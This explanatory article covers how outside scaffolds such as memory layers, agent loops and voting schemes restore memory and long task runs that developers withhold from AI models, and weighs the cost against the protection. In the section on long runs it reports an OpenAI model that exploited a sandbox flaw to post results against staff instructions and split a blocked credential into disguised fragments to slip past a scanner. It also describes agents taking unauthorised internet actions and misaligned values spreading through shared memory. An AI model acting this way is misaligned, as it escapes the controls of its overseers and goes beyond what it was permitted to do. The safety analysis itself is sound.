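# Third-party scaffolds that restore capabilities withheld from frontier AI models

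## What it means to withhold memory or long tasks from a model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Most are language models, which are programs that take in and produce text. A company that develops one can try to make it safer by withholding a capability, such as memory between sessions or the ability to work on one task for days. Outsiders who can send text to the model can then write software that supplies much of what the developer left out. Engineers call this software a scaffold, or harness, and it is third-party when someone other than the developer builds or runs it. Users lose less from a restriction they can work around, but it may also provide less protection.

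### What happens in one call

A language model takes text as input and computes a continuation, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. One such exchange is a call. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and an ordinary call doesn't change them. The model is therefore stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between calls, so somebody has to include any earlier text it needs in the new input. OpenAI's documentation describes each request as "independent and stateless" and gives the example of a knock-knock joke, where the programmer has to send the earlier lines again along with the new one to get to the punchline.

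A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens in a single request, counting the input, the output and any reasoning the model generates before its answer. In *Understanding the context window*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, likens it to working memory. Every message and reply stays in the window, so a conversation steadily fills it. When it is full, some chat products drop the oldest messages, while the service that programmers use for newer Claude models returns an error. Context windows have become large. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model on contexts of up to one million tokens, about the length of several long novels.

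People who chat with these systems rarely notice this, because the chat product stores the transcript and sends it back with each new message, so the model appears to remember. OpenAI also sells conversation storage to programmers. Its service can keep a conversation under a permanent identifier that works across sessions and devices, though customers who chain responses together still pay for all the earlier input tokens at every turn. The service can also carry a model's reasoning from one call to the next in encrypted form, which outsiders can send back but cannot read. A model's native state is the reasoning and compressed history that the developer's own service carries between calls in this way.

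### An assistant that forgets every evening

Suppose an office manager gives an AI assistant the month-long project of moving a firm of forty people to a new building. The assistant is good at the work, but it forgets everything every evening. On Tuesday morning it has no record that it booked a removal company on Monday, or that the landlord will not release the keys before the 20th.

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) compares a model without memory to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who has knowledge and skills but cannot learn anything new. That person could do simple office tasks from written instructions. But even data entry has recurring errors and odd cases that an ordinary worker soon learns to spot, and longer projects depend on remembering which parts are done.

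The assistant lacks persistence, the ability to use information from earlier sessions in later ones. It also has a short horizon, meaning the limit on how long or for how many steps a system can work on one task before it fails or somebody stops it. A system can have persistence without a long horizon, or the reverse. An assistant that ran for thirty days without a break would have a long horizon and need no memory between sessions. One that worked ten minutes at a time, but first read its notes from earlier sessions, would have persistence, and its short sessions could add up to a month's work.

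That notebook is close to the simplest possible scaffold. The office manager, or a company she pays, writes a program that asks the assistant each evening for a summary of the day, saves it, and puts it at the top of the next morning's input, all without changing the model. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, defines scaffolding as code built around a language model to augment its capabilities, and excludes methods that alter the model's internals, such as further training. A scaffold feeds the model its inputs, runs the tools it calls and stores its outputs. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes scaffolds that give a model a web browser or a code editor, feed a model's output back as its next prompt, or set several models to work on one problem. AISafety.info expects users to build scaffolds around any model once it is released, and wants safety testers to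 try them first.

### Why a developer might withhold them

Withholding memory or long runs makes a model less useful, which is part of what researchers call the alignment tax. The safety argument for accepting that loss is that it helps keep tests representative of real use. Before release, a developer runs the model through many sessions and looks for bad behaviour. If every real session starts from the same blank state and lasts about as long as the tested ones, the tests are a fair sample of what will follow. Memory makes real sessions differ from the tested ones. On day 20 of the office move, an assistant with a notebook would be working from nineteen days of its own notes, a state no tester had ever put it in. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains that testers might build an artificial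 memory bank of the right size but could not reproduce the long chain of events that determines what a real one contains.

Long runs cause similar trouble. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. It did things that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. Staff had told it to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the experiment's public instructions called for posting to the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model followed those. Its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network, blocked the post. Earlier models had given up when this happened, but this one found a vulnerability after an hour and posted the results, which a ten-minute test would have missed.

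Herd argues that a model that learns during use may also acquire beliefs that change how it acts on its existing values. If it stores the conclusion that "people" includes some AI systems, its training to be helpful and harmless to people would also apply to those systems. Redwood Research describes a model that only occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. One instance leaves a note about this in shared memory, later instances read the note and act on it, and the rare disposition becomes common. A nightly wipe would remove the note before any other session could read it. The mechanism is plausible, but Redwood Research called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. Herd also points to anecdotes in which a model's professed values shifted within one long conversation. If those accounts are accurate, a developer would have to limit session length as well as memory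 between sessions.

A short session also leaves a model less room for plans made up of steps that can pass inspection individually. OpenAI's long-running model once tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. After a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt, the model split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran.

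A wipe also erases mistakes. If the assistant misreads the lease on Monday and concludes that the firm must leave by the 10th, a wipe gives it another chance to read the lease correctly on Tuesday. If it keeps a notebook, it may record the wrong date and base the rest of the month's plan on it. Redwood Research therefore suggests periodic deletion of memory, separate memory banks, and some instances with no memory. But a wipe also deletes corrections. If the manager explains on Monday that two columns in the supplier's spreadsheet are swapped, she will have to explain it again on Tuesday. Herd doubts that anyone can neatly separate the learning that shifts a model's values from the learning that makes it useful.

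The remaining benefit of withholding memory or long tasks is time. After the failures, OpenAI paused internal access to its model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a run and can halt it. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It then restored limited access. This is good evidence that a developer can use a pause to improve safeguards, but weaker evidence for withholding long runs altogether, since OpenAI learned of the failures only because its own staff were using the model for long runs.

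All these benefits depend on what reaches the model's input. If the manager's notebook program keeps supplying old notes, day 20 differs from the tests at least as much as it would if the developer had built the memory.

### Bing's five turns

Microsoft once publicly and deliberately limited how long a chatbot's conversations could be, at short notice. It had launched a chat feature for its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, as a preview for selected testers with no limit on conversation length. Within days, users were posting strange exchanges. Prakash (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the chatbot had told a *Washington Post* journalist it felt "betrayed and angry" on learning that it was talking to the press.

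On 15 February, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. A few sessions had lasted two hours. Microsoft attributed the problems to very long sessions, which could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and to the model sometimes mirroring the user's tone.

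That Friday, Microsoft announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that it was capping conversations at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, with each turn consisting of one question and one reply. Users had to clear the context at the end of each session, so the change shortened tasks and also stopped the model from carrying context between sessions. Microsoft's stated reason was that the model could become confused, which is as much a concern about quality as about safety. It expected users to lose little, because the vast majority found their answers within 5 turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

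The cap also helped protect the chatbot's guardrails, which the announcement did not mention. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* pointed out that people had been getting past the guardrails with a series of carefully chosen messages, and five turns left little room for that. Many users disliked the change. Some said the bot's eccentricities had made it interesting, and others wanted longer search sessions. A user could presumably have built a manual scaffold by pasting a summary of the old chat into a new one.

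Microsoft began to relax its chat limits within a week. In *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, it raised the cap to 6 turns per session and 60 per day and promised further increases. It added that internal testing would not typically find such long conversations. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, made the same point in a news story on the website of the Boston broadcaster GBH (2023), saying that a company can find only so much in a laboratory.

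Microsoft then raised the limit to 10 turns and, in March, to 15, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reports that it rose to 20 in mid-March and to 30 on 1 June. After about a month, the limit had passed the length at which Microsoft first saw trouble, and in fifteen weeks it had grown sixfold. In May Microsoft (2023) was already advertising chat history and persistent chats. OnMSFT reported that by September Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin was saying that nobody reached 30 turns and that the limit served mainly to slow down bots and remind people to start a new chat.

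It is hard to tell how much the cap protected users. Microsoft's announcements don't include counts of bad replies before and after the cap. The company also barred Bing from discussing itself the day it imposed the cap, and it kept changing the model as it loosened the limit, so any improvement had several possible causes.

### What leading developers withhold in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now sell models with memory and the ability to work on long tasks. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it advertised that the model could work autonomously for longer than any earlier Claude. It also reported that access to persistent files improved the model's play at the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved the play of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In September, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra with a new way for its coding agent, Codex, to preserve and retrieve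 context when the context window fills. According to InfoQ, Codex keeps notes from one window to the next and can search earlier windows for requirements and test results.

Anthropic withholds Fable 5's help on certain subjects for safety reasons. Separate AI systems look for requests that are about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that are aimed at distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), and pass them to Opus 4.8. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A small group of approved organisations gets the same model under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards lifted.

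OpenAI's pause of its long-running model comes closest to a real case of a leading developer withholding long runs for safety. The pause applied to the company's own staff, and OpenAI ended it by adding monitoring and further training while keeping the long runs. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic temporarily halted some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after AI agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet. This limited training but did not take memory or long runs away from customers.

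Some researchers want the law to limit agents that plan far ahead, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to withhold persistence or long runs from its customers for safety reasons. Most of the evidence on scaffolds therefore comes from limits set by test rules, product design or pricing. In 2025, for example, Anthropic offered its million-token context window only to larger customers and charged extra for long requests. Such cases can show how much of a missing capability outside software can restore, but they bear on safety only by analogy because those limits were not meant to prevent harm.

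## How outside software rebuilds memory and long task runs

The office manager's notebook program puts everything it has saved at the top of each morning's input. By the third week of the move, that includes pages about parking permits and carpet samples, and the manager pays for every token. The model is also more likely to miss any single line in a longer input. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) cites experiments in which models recalled information from the middle of a long input less reliably than from its beginning or end. A memory layer is a scaffold component designed to avoid these problems. It selects what to store, retrieves what is relevant, and adds only that to the model's input.

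### One fact on its way through a memory layer

On Monday the manager types, "The landlord won't give us the keys before the 20th, so don't book the movers any earlier." The scaffold sends this message and a few earlier ones to a language model, often a small, cheap one, with a prompt to list anything worth remembering. The model returns one line, "landlord will release keys on the 20th". This step, called extraction, has already changed "not before the 20th" to "on the 20th" and dropped the instruction about the movers.

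The scaffold then stores the line, most simply as text in a file that a person can read and correct. Many systems also compute an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate model derives from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Others make the line part of a graph, in which "landlord" and "keys" are nodes and the promise to release the keys links them. Du notes that collections of embeddings, or vectors, grow easily to millions of records, but they can show only which record is most similar to a question, not what caused what. A graph keeps such relationships if the software identified them correctly.

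Later that week the manager asks, "Can the movers come on the 18th?" The scaffold computes an embedding of the question, compares it with the stored ones and takes the closest matches, perhaps ten. The question mentions neither the keys nor the landlord, so several removal quotes may rank above the relevant record. Keyword search, which scores records by the words they share with the question, is good at finding names and invoice numbers but would do no better here. It can also miss other forms of the same word. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), from a company that sells a memory layer, reports that searching for "what meetings did I attend?" used to miss records about "attending a meeting". One remedy Du describes is to have a model rewrite the question first, so that the scaffold also searches for, say, "access to the new building".

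The scaffold pastes whatever it found above the manager's question and calls the main model.

On the 12th the landlord postpones the handover to the 27th, so the old date in the memory store is now wrong. Similarity search won't filter it out, because the old and new entries are about the same thing. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Storage to Experience* that outdated knowledge can still look highly relevant to a search after it has stopped being true. The scaffold has to overwrite the old date, keep both dates, or mark the old one as expired. Deletion can involve several records. If an employee asks the firm to remove her home address, the scaffold may have to find and delete the stored entry, its embedding, the original message and any summary that mentions it.

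Du writes the whole cycle as two equations, which in slightly simplified form are:

action = π(input, R(memory, input), goals)

new memory = U(memory, input, action, result)

Here π is the model, R reads from the store, and U updates the store after each action. An outsider who cannot change π can still write R and U. Because each equation's output is an input to the other, a wrong entry can lead to later entries that seem to support it. For example, if the assistant books the movers for the 20th because of a wrong entry, U adds a booking to the store that seems to confirm that entry.

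### MemGPT: moving text in and out of the window

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) bases its design on computer operating systems. A computer that runs short of fast memory moves some data to disk and fetches it back when a program needs it. MemGPT treats the context window as the fast memory and a set of databases as the disk. The window holds fixed instructions, a small block of notes the model can rewrite, and a queue of recent messages. MemGPT also saves every message in a permanent, searchable database.

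When the context window is about 70% full, the scaffold inserts a warning so the model can save what it considers important before the window fills. When the window is full, the scaffold replaces a large batch of old messages with a summary of those messages and the previous summary. The model manages the rest of its memory itself by outputting commands to save or search for information. The scaffold checks and runs each command, then returns the result.

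If the assistant writes the landlord's condition into its notes on Monday, the condition appears in every later call. When the date changes, the assistant replaces the line. If it never makes the note, the message drops out of the window at the next clear-out and survives only in the summary, if at all. Each later summary condenses the one before, and Du warns that rare but important details tend to get lost. In Du's example, an instruction never to touch a company's live database survives one round of summarising but is gone by the third.

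The landlord's original message is still in the database, but the assistant has to decide to search for it, and it has no reason to if the summary no longer mentions any condition. MemGPT therefore loses very little from storage, but its weakness is that the model may not search for what it needs.

The researchers later founded a company, Letta, and now use the name MemGPT only for the design pattern. In February 2026 Letta introduced a different memory system for its coding agent, which stores memory in ordinary files tracked by git, the version-control system programmers use for code. The prompt always includes the names of all the files, so the model has some idea of what it can look up, along with the full contents of the files in one folder. Git keeps earlier versions, so the old handover date could still be recovered. One background process reviews recent conversations and saves what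 matters, and another periodically reorganizes the memory into 15 to 25 files. A month later Letta announced that it would remove the older MemGPT-style commands from its service.

### Mem0: short facts

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a separate model, rather than the main one, manages stored memories. This model reads each new exchange, along with a summary of the conversation and the previous ten messages, and extracts short facts. For each fact, the software retrieves the ten most similar facts already in the store. The model then adds the new fact, updates an old one, deletes an old one that the new fact contradicts, or does nothing.

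With this design, the postponement would probably replace "the 20th" with "the 27th". The store stays short and current but loses the history. If the firm later wants compensation for the week's delay, its assistant will no longer have the date that the landlord first promised. In April 2026, Mem0 reported that overwriting in its own product had sometimes erased key information and that deletions had removed facts people needed later. The old version also tended to ignore the assistant's statements, such as a confirmation that it had booked a flight. In the office move, those statements would include Monday's booking of the removal company.

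The redesigned Mem0 adds new memories without deleting old ones, so it keeps both the old date and the new one. It also gives the assistant's own statements as much weight as the user's. Conflicts are now left for the model that answers the question, which has to work out which date holds, instead of being resolved when memories are written. Mem0 rolled the change out automatically to customers of its hosted service. In the company's own tests on histories of a million tokens, the redesigned system did worst at resolving contradictions. At ten million tokens, it did worst on questions about time and the order of events, because so much of the stored material looked alike.

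### Zep: a graph with dates

Zep is a commercial service built on an open-source program called Graphiti, according to Zep's *Context Graph overview*. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how the service stores each fact as a link in a graph and keeps the original message it came from. Each fact can have four dates: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when Zep added it, and when Zep marked it as out of date.

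When the landlord postpones the handover, a language model compares the new fact with related ones already in the graph. If the model detects the contradiction, Zep marks the old fact as valid only until the new one takes effect. Zep keeps the old fact, so the assistant could answer both "When do we get the keys?" and "When did we first expect them?"

Zep can still give the model a wrong date. It compares a new fact only with the related facts that a search finds, so if the search misses a contradiction, both dates stay marked as valid. Zep also gives priority to new information. If a colleague who missed the news writes on the 15th that the keys are coming on the 20th, her mistake could displace the correct date. The model receives facts, date ranges and short descriptions of the people and things involved, but not the original message, so an extraction error reaches the model even though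 the correct wording is still in storage.

*Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for recording dates but ignoring them when it searches. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) adds that Zep has no way of forgetting, so it treats last Tuesday's parking permit as being as important as the size of the firm. In its tests, a baseline system built on Graphiti gave outdated answers to 43% of questions about facts that had changed several times, although the test had only 44 such questions and the paper was proposing a fix.

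All of these designs rewrite what people said before the model sees it again. In *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared twelve memory systems and concluded that each layer of summary or extraction discards information. In their tests of one system, LightMem, storing users' original words led to better answers than storing summaries or a compressed version. Two of the researchers work for the maker of another system in the comparison, but that matters little when LightMem is compared only with itself. They also found that Zep handled updated facts best, and that Mem0, apparently in its older form, was among the systems that did poorly.

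In April 2026 Letta argued that memory cannot be added to an agent as a plugin, because managing the context is a core job of the harness. Letta has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells a whole harness and competes with Mem0 and Zep, whose products customers add to an existing harness. In both designs the memory is outside the model, so third parties can build it.

### Looking things up in documents

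Much of what the office assistant needs is in the lease, the floor plans and the suppliers' contracts rather than in past conversations. Retrieval-augmented generation, a technique from 2020, handles these documents in much the same way as remembered facts. The scaffold cuts each document into passages, computes an embedding for each, and inserts the best matches when a question comes in. The model can then answer from a document that was not in its training data and is too long for its window.

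Retrieved passages can be too short or too long. A single sentence from the lease may say "subject to clause 14" and be useless without that clause, while a twenty-page passage makes the answer hard to find. Du recommends indexing documents at several passage sizes and having the search software select among them. Document retrieval is simpler than a memory layer because it usually only reads. The lease stays the same from one question to the next, so the software doesn't have to resolve contradictions that it introduced.

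### Loops, restarts and timers

An assistant needs more than memory to work for days, because a model produces one response and then stops. The scaffold keeps it going by running it in a loop. First, the scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and an email account. The model outputs a request to use one of them. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time, steps or money. Software that runs a model this way is usually called an agent.

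Du traces the pattern to ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternated between written reasoning and actions, and the growing record served as short-term memory. Reflexion, published the following year, had the model write a critique of each failed attempt and read it before trying again. AutoGPT popularized the loop in March 2023. The free program took a goal from the user and repeatedly called OpenAI's GPT-4 to plan and carry out the next action, though it often got stuck repeating the same steps.

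Every turn of the loop lengthens the input until it fills the context window. The scaffold can then summarise, as MemGPT does, or restart with a fresh context. Before a restart, the model writes a progress file listing what it has finished, what it tried without success and what comes next. The new session receives only the goal, the file and an instruction to continue. This clears away dead ends and stale tool results, but it also loses anything the file omits. If Monday's file records a booking but not the deposit deadline, Tuesday's session may miss the deadline. Programming suits restarts better than most work because the code itself shows much of what earlier sessions did.

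MemGPT could already run on a schedule with no user present. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that the programmer Peter Steinberger first released under another name in November 2025, made the idea popular. It runs on the user's own computer, takes messages through ordinary chat apps and calls whichever company's model the user has connected, which has led to disputes over access. Every half hour by default, a timer prompts it to have the model read a checklist and decide whether anything needs doing. Its long-term memory consists of text files that the model writes and rereads. To the user, the assistant appears to have been working for months, even though the model may run for only a few seconds at a time and retain nothing.

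### Why long runs fail

A system that works for months takes so many steps that even a small error rate can make failure likely. Suppose that the model gets each step right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. A run of s steps then succeeds with probability p^s. If p is 0.99, a 1,000-step run succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, and the chance of success drops below one half at step 69. If the model made only one error in 1,000 steps, the chance of success would stay above one half for about 690 steps, roughly ten times as long.

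Progress files improve these odds considerably if the scaffold can check the work. Suppose the scaffold divides the 1,000 steps into 20 stretches of 50, saves the result after each stretch, and has a reliable test of whether the stretch went well. Each stretch succeeds about 60% of the time, so it needs 1.65 attempts on average, and the whole job takes roughly 1,650 steps. Programmers often have such tests, but the office manager usually doesn't and may not find out that the assistant booked the wrong lift until the van arrives.

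Without a test, the scaffold can ask for each step several times and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, keep sampling until one answer leads every other by k votes. They analyse the worst case, in which all the wrong samples agree with one another. The correct answer then wins with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

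The formula comes from an old gambling problem. If a sequence of votes ends with the correct answer k ahead, swapping every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped sequence. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the overall odds that the correct answer wins.

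With p = 0.99 and k = 3, each step fails about once in a million tries, and the 1,000-step run succeeds 99.9% of the time. This takes just over three calls per step instead of one. A run of a million steps would succeed only 36% of the time with k = 3, but about 99% of the time with k = 4. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long runs need only slightly more calls per step than moderately long ones.

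The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the task separates into small steps whose answers the software can compare. If the model misreads a confusing clause in the lease six times out of ten, and the misreadings agree, voting with k = 3 lowers the chance of a correct reading from 40% to 23%. The whole run can then be no more reliable than that one step. If each sample covered all 1,000 steps, only one in 23,000 would be entirely right, and the scaffold would need tens of thousands of samples to find three that were.

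The basic formula, p^s, can also underestimate the chance of success because it describes a task in which nobody notices a mistake until the end. In an office move, many mistakes do no lasting harm, and an assistant that gets an error message or an annoyed reply can correct itself.

### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues tested the voting method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, leading models usually succeeded with five or six disks and almost never with many more.

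Their system, MAKER, makes a separate set of calls for every move. Each call contains the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model must return the next move and the resulting position. The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, and set k to 3. They discarded any reply that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because in earlier trials the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in such replies. MAKER completed the puzzle without a wrong move. At the error rate they measured for short replies, roughly one in 1,000, a single unaided run would have had less than a one in 10^450 chance of doing the same.

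The run needed at least three replies for each move, or more than 3.1 million in total. The researchers estimated that choosing gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but they found its hosting service less reliable.

The errors were still somewhat correlated. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding suspicious replies reduced the correlation enough for the voting to work.

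The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The prompt supplies the strategy, so the model never has to plan. A short description of the disks contains everything the next call needs. With the strategy fixed, each position has only one correct move, so software can compare answers character by character. The researchers could also measure the error rate in advance because they knew the answers. Little of this is true of an office move. Three sensible replies to "Which removal company should we use?" might name three different companies, and a good choice depends on the budget, the lift and what the landlord said last week. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution, not insight, and that some important problems may not break down this way. They have begun to let the model divide up tasks itself, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

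MAKER shows that outside software can let a weak model complete much longer tasks when someone can specify the work one step at a time. It provides much less evidence about open-ended projects, where people most want long runs.

### What outside software cannot reach

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) distinguishes memory stored as text or similar discrete units, memory in a model's parameters, and memory in its internal numerical states. Someone who can reach a model only through the developer's service can build little beyond text memory.

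A scaffold cannot search or correct the model's encrypted reasoning, or pass it to another company's model. A progress file is only a partial substitute, because it contains only what the model wrote in it. For example, it may record that the model chose one removal company over two others, and even give a reason.

A scaffold also doesn't change the model's weights, which are its learned parameters. If a model tends to confuse British and American dates, a scaffold can include a daily warning in its notes, but the model will tend to confuse them again whenever the warning is missing. With an open-weight model, outsiders can also train the model itself.

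Scaffolds can store some skills in written form. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, saved each routine that worked as a small program and reused it later. Other skills need training. Hu and colleagues write that developers have largely built reasoning and tool use into the models themselves through reinforcement learning. Keeping good notes also seems to depend partly on training. Du describes a system called Agentic Memory, which trained a model to manage its own memory, and the model learned to summarise before its context window was full, though no one had told it to.

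The same scaffold helps some models more than others. On questions about earlier conversations, MemGPT raised GPT-4's accuracy about twice as much as it raised the older GPT-3.5's. Anthropic's result with Slay the Spire also supports this.

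## How a scaffold changes the cost and the protection of a restriction

The office manager's notebook program works around the nightly wipe, but it may restore some of the danger along with the usefulness. It improves the restriction's trade-off only if it restores a larger share of the usefulness than of the danger.

### Alignment tax

According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, the computer scientist Paul Christiano used the phrase in a 2019 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, and credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent. He called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He posted the slides as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). In a comment there, Rohin Shah pointed out that Christiano's diagram showed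 the tax only under giving an AI the right motives, not under making AI competent or coping with its effects.

Withholding memory doesn't fit that branch well, because it leaves an assistant's motives unchanged and only reduces its chances to act on them. Common usage is broader, though. EA Forum's *alignment tax* page defines the term as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI, and gives "safety tax" as another name. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page counts developers' time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. In this sense, the usefulness people lose because of a restriction is a tax.

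Christiano saw two ways to deal with the alignment tax: get people to bear it, or make it smaller. A third-party scaffold makes it smaller for users without any effort by the developer. Unlike a better alignment technique, however, the scaffold may also remove the protection that the restriction provided.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates lost performance, the expense of the alignment work, and the time that work adds before release. Withholding memory is mainly a performance tax, since leaving a feature out costs a developer little. If the developer holds memory back until its safeguards are ready, the delay is a time tax as well.

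*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it reduces capability only slightly and is simple to implement. A small measured loss of capability is therefore a strong argument for a restriction, and it matters why the loss is small.

### Cost and protection

The arithmetic in this section is this reference's own, and the numbers are only illustrative. Let C be the gross cost of a restriction, meaning the usefulness lost when nobody works around it. Let P be its protection, the reduction in expected harm. A scaffold recovers a share v of the lost usefulness and a share h of the removed harm. What remains is:

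net cost = (1 − v)C

remaining protection = (1 − h)P

Dividing the second by the first gives the protection that users get for each unit of usefulness they still lose:

remaining protection / net cost = (P/C) × (1 − h)/(1 − v)

Without a scaffold, the ratio is P/C. The scaffold multiplies it by (1 − h)/(1 − v), which is greater than 1 only if h is smaller than v.

Suppose that out of every hundred office moves, the assistant completes 80 with the developer's memory, 30 without it, and 70 with the notebook program instead. The gross cost of the restriction is 50 moves. The notebook recovers 40 of them, so v is 0.8 and the net cost is 10. Expected harm, measured on a separate scale, is 10 units with the developer's memory and 2 without it, so the restriction removes 8 units before the notebook is added. These figures don't determine how much of that harm the notebook brings back, so the table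 shows three possibilities. Its last column gives the break-even point, which is the minimum number of completed moves a person must be willing to give up to avoid one unit of harm for the restriction to be worth having.

| Case | Net cost | Remaining protection | Protection per unit of cost | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 50 | 8 | 0.16 | 6.25 moves |
| Scaffold, h = 0.4 | 10 | 4.8 | 0.48 | 2.1 moves |
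| Scaffold, h = 0.8 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 6.25 moves |
| Scaffold, h = 0.95 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 25 moves |

When h is 0.8, the scaffold restores harm and usefulness in the same proportion, so the ratio of harm prevented to usefulness lost stays the same, though both amounts are smaller. That ratio triples when h is 0.4 and falls to a quarter of its original value when h is 0.95.

People can still be worse off when the ratio improves, because total protection falls whenever h is above zero. When h is 0.4, the notebook restores 40 moves and 3.2 units of harm, or 12.5 moves per unit of harm. Someone who would give up 10 moves to avoid a unit of harm should therefore welcome the notebook, but someone who would give up 20 should prefer that it didn't exist. For the second person, the original restriction provided protection worth 160 moves and lost 50, a net gain of 110. The weakened restriction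 provides protection worth 96 moves and loses 10, a net gain of 86. If h is 0.95, the same person should want the developer to drop the restriction, because the remaining protection is worth only 8 moves and the restriction still loses 10.

Either share can exceed 1. A memory company might build a better memory system than the developer's, which would push v above 1. A badly secured notebook could leak the home addresses of forty employees, a danger the developer's version might not have posed. Enough new dangers like this would push h above 1.

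When harmful and harmless projects need the same thing, h and v should be close. A fraudster who poses as a supplier for a month needs to remember what he told each victim, much as the office manager needs to remember what she told the landlord. The two shares can differ if, for example, outside memory is easier to inspect than the developer's own, or if the worst harms need something a notebook cannot supply.

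### Why a low cost can be a bad sign

Suppose users lose 10 moves in a hundred under each of two restrictions. The first blocks a feature that few people need, and nobody has worked around it. It removes 8 units of harm. The second is the nightly wipe after everyone has installed the notebook, and with h at 0.8 it removes 1.6 units. Customers surveyed would be equally content with both restrictions, although the first removes five times as much harm.

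If a scaffold were perfect, v and h would both equal 1, so users would lose nothing and the restriction would protect nobody. The developer could still truthfully say that its model has no memory. The restriction would look like the best safety measure available if it were judged only by its alignment tax.

A developer can make this mistake honestly if separate teams measure cost and protection. Suppose the product team studies real customers, who use scaffolds, and finds a cost of 10, while the safety team tests the bare model and finds protection of 8. Dividing protection by cost gives 0.8, five times the original ratio. If h is 0.8, the correct figure is 0.16. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, argues for measuring safety and usefulness together. For a restriction, that means running both sets of tests on the same model with the same scaffold attached.

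### Choosing what to compare

The 80 moves in the example are for the unrestricted assistant used as it comes, but customers can add outside memory to it too. If a good scaffold raises it from 80 to 90, customers of the restricted assistant, at 70, are 20 moves worse off, twice the loss calculated above.

The choice of scaffold can greatly affect how many problems a model solves. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of a set of coding problems with one scaffold and 53.6% with another. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, scores ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and some of that difference came from the change of model.

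An elaborate scaffold also needs to be compared with a simple one. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave different scaffolds the same model, the same hardware and 24 hours to build machine-learning systems. Before that, they had compared a model that could only write out a program with one that could also read files and run code itself. The ability to read files and run code made by far the largest difference, while search procedures and teams of agents added no statistically significant gain. Anyone who compared an elaborate scaffold only with a model that could not run code would credit the elaborate parts with a gain that a very short program can provide.

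Brilliantov and colleagues also warn that published differences between scaffolds can be smaller than run-to-run variation. This is a bigger problem when one score is subtracted from another. If the notebook's score of 70 could be off by 3 in either direction, the net cost could be anything from 7 to 13.

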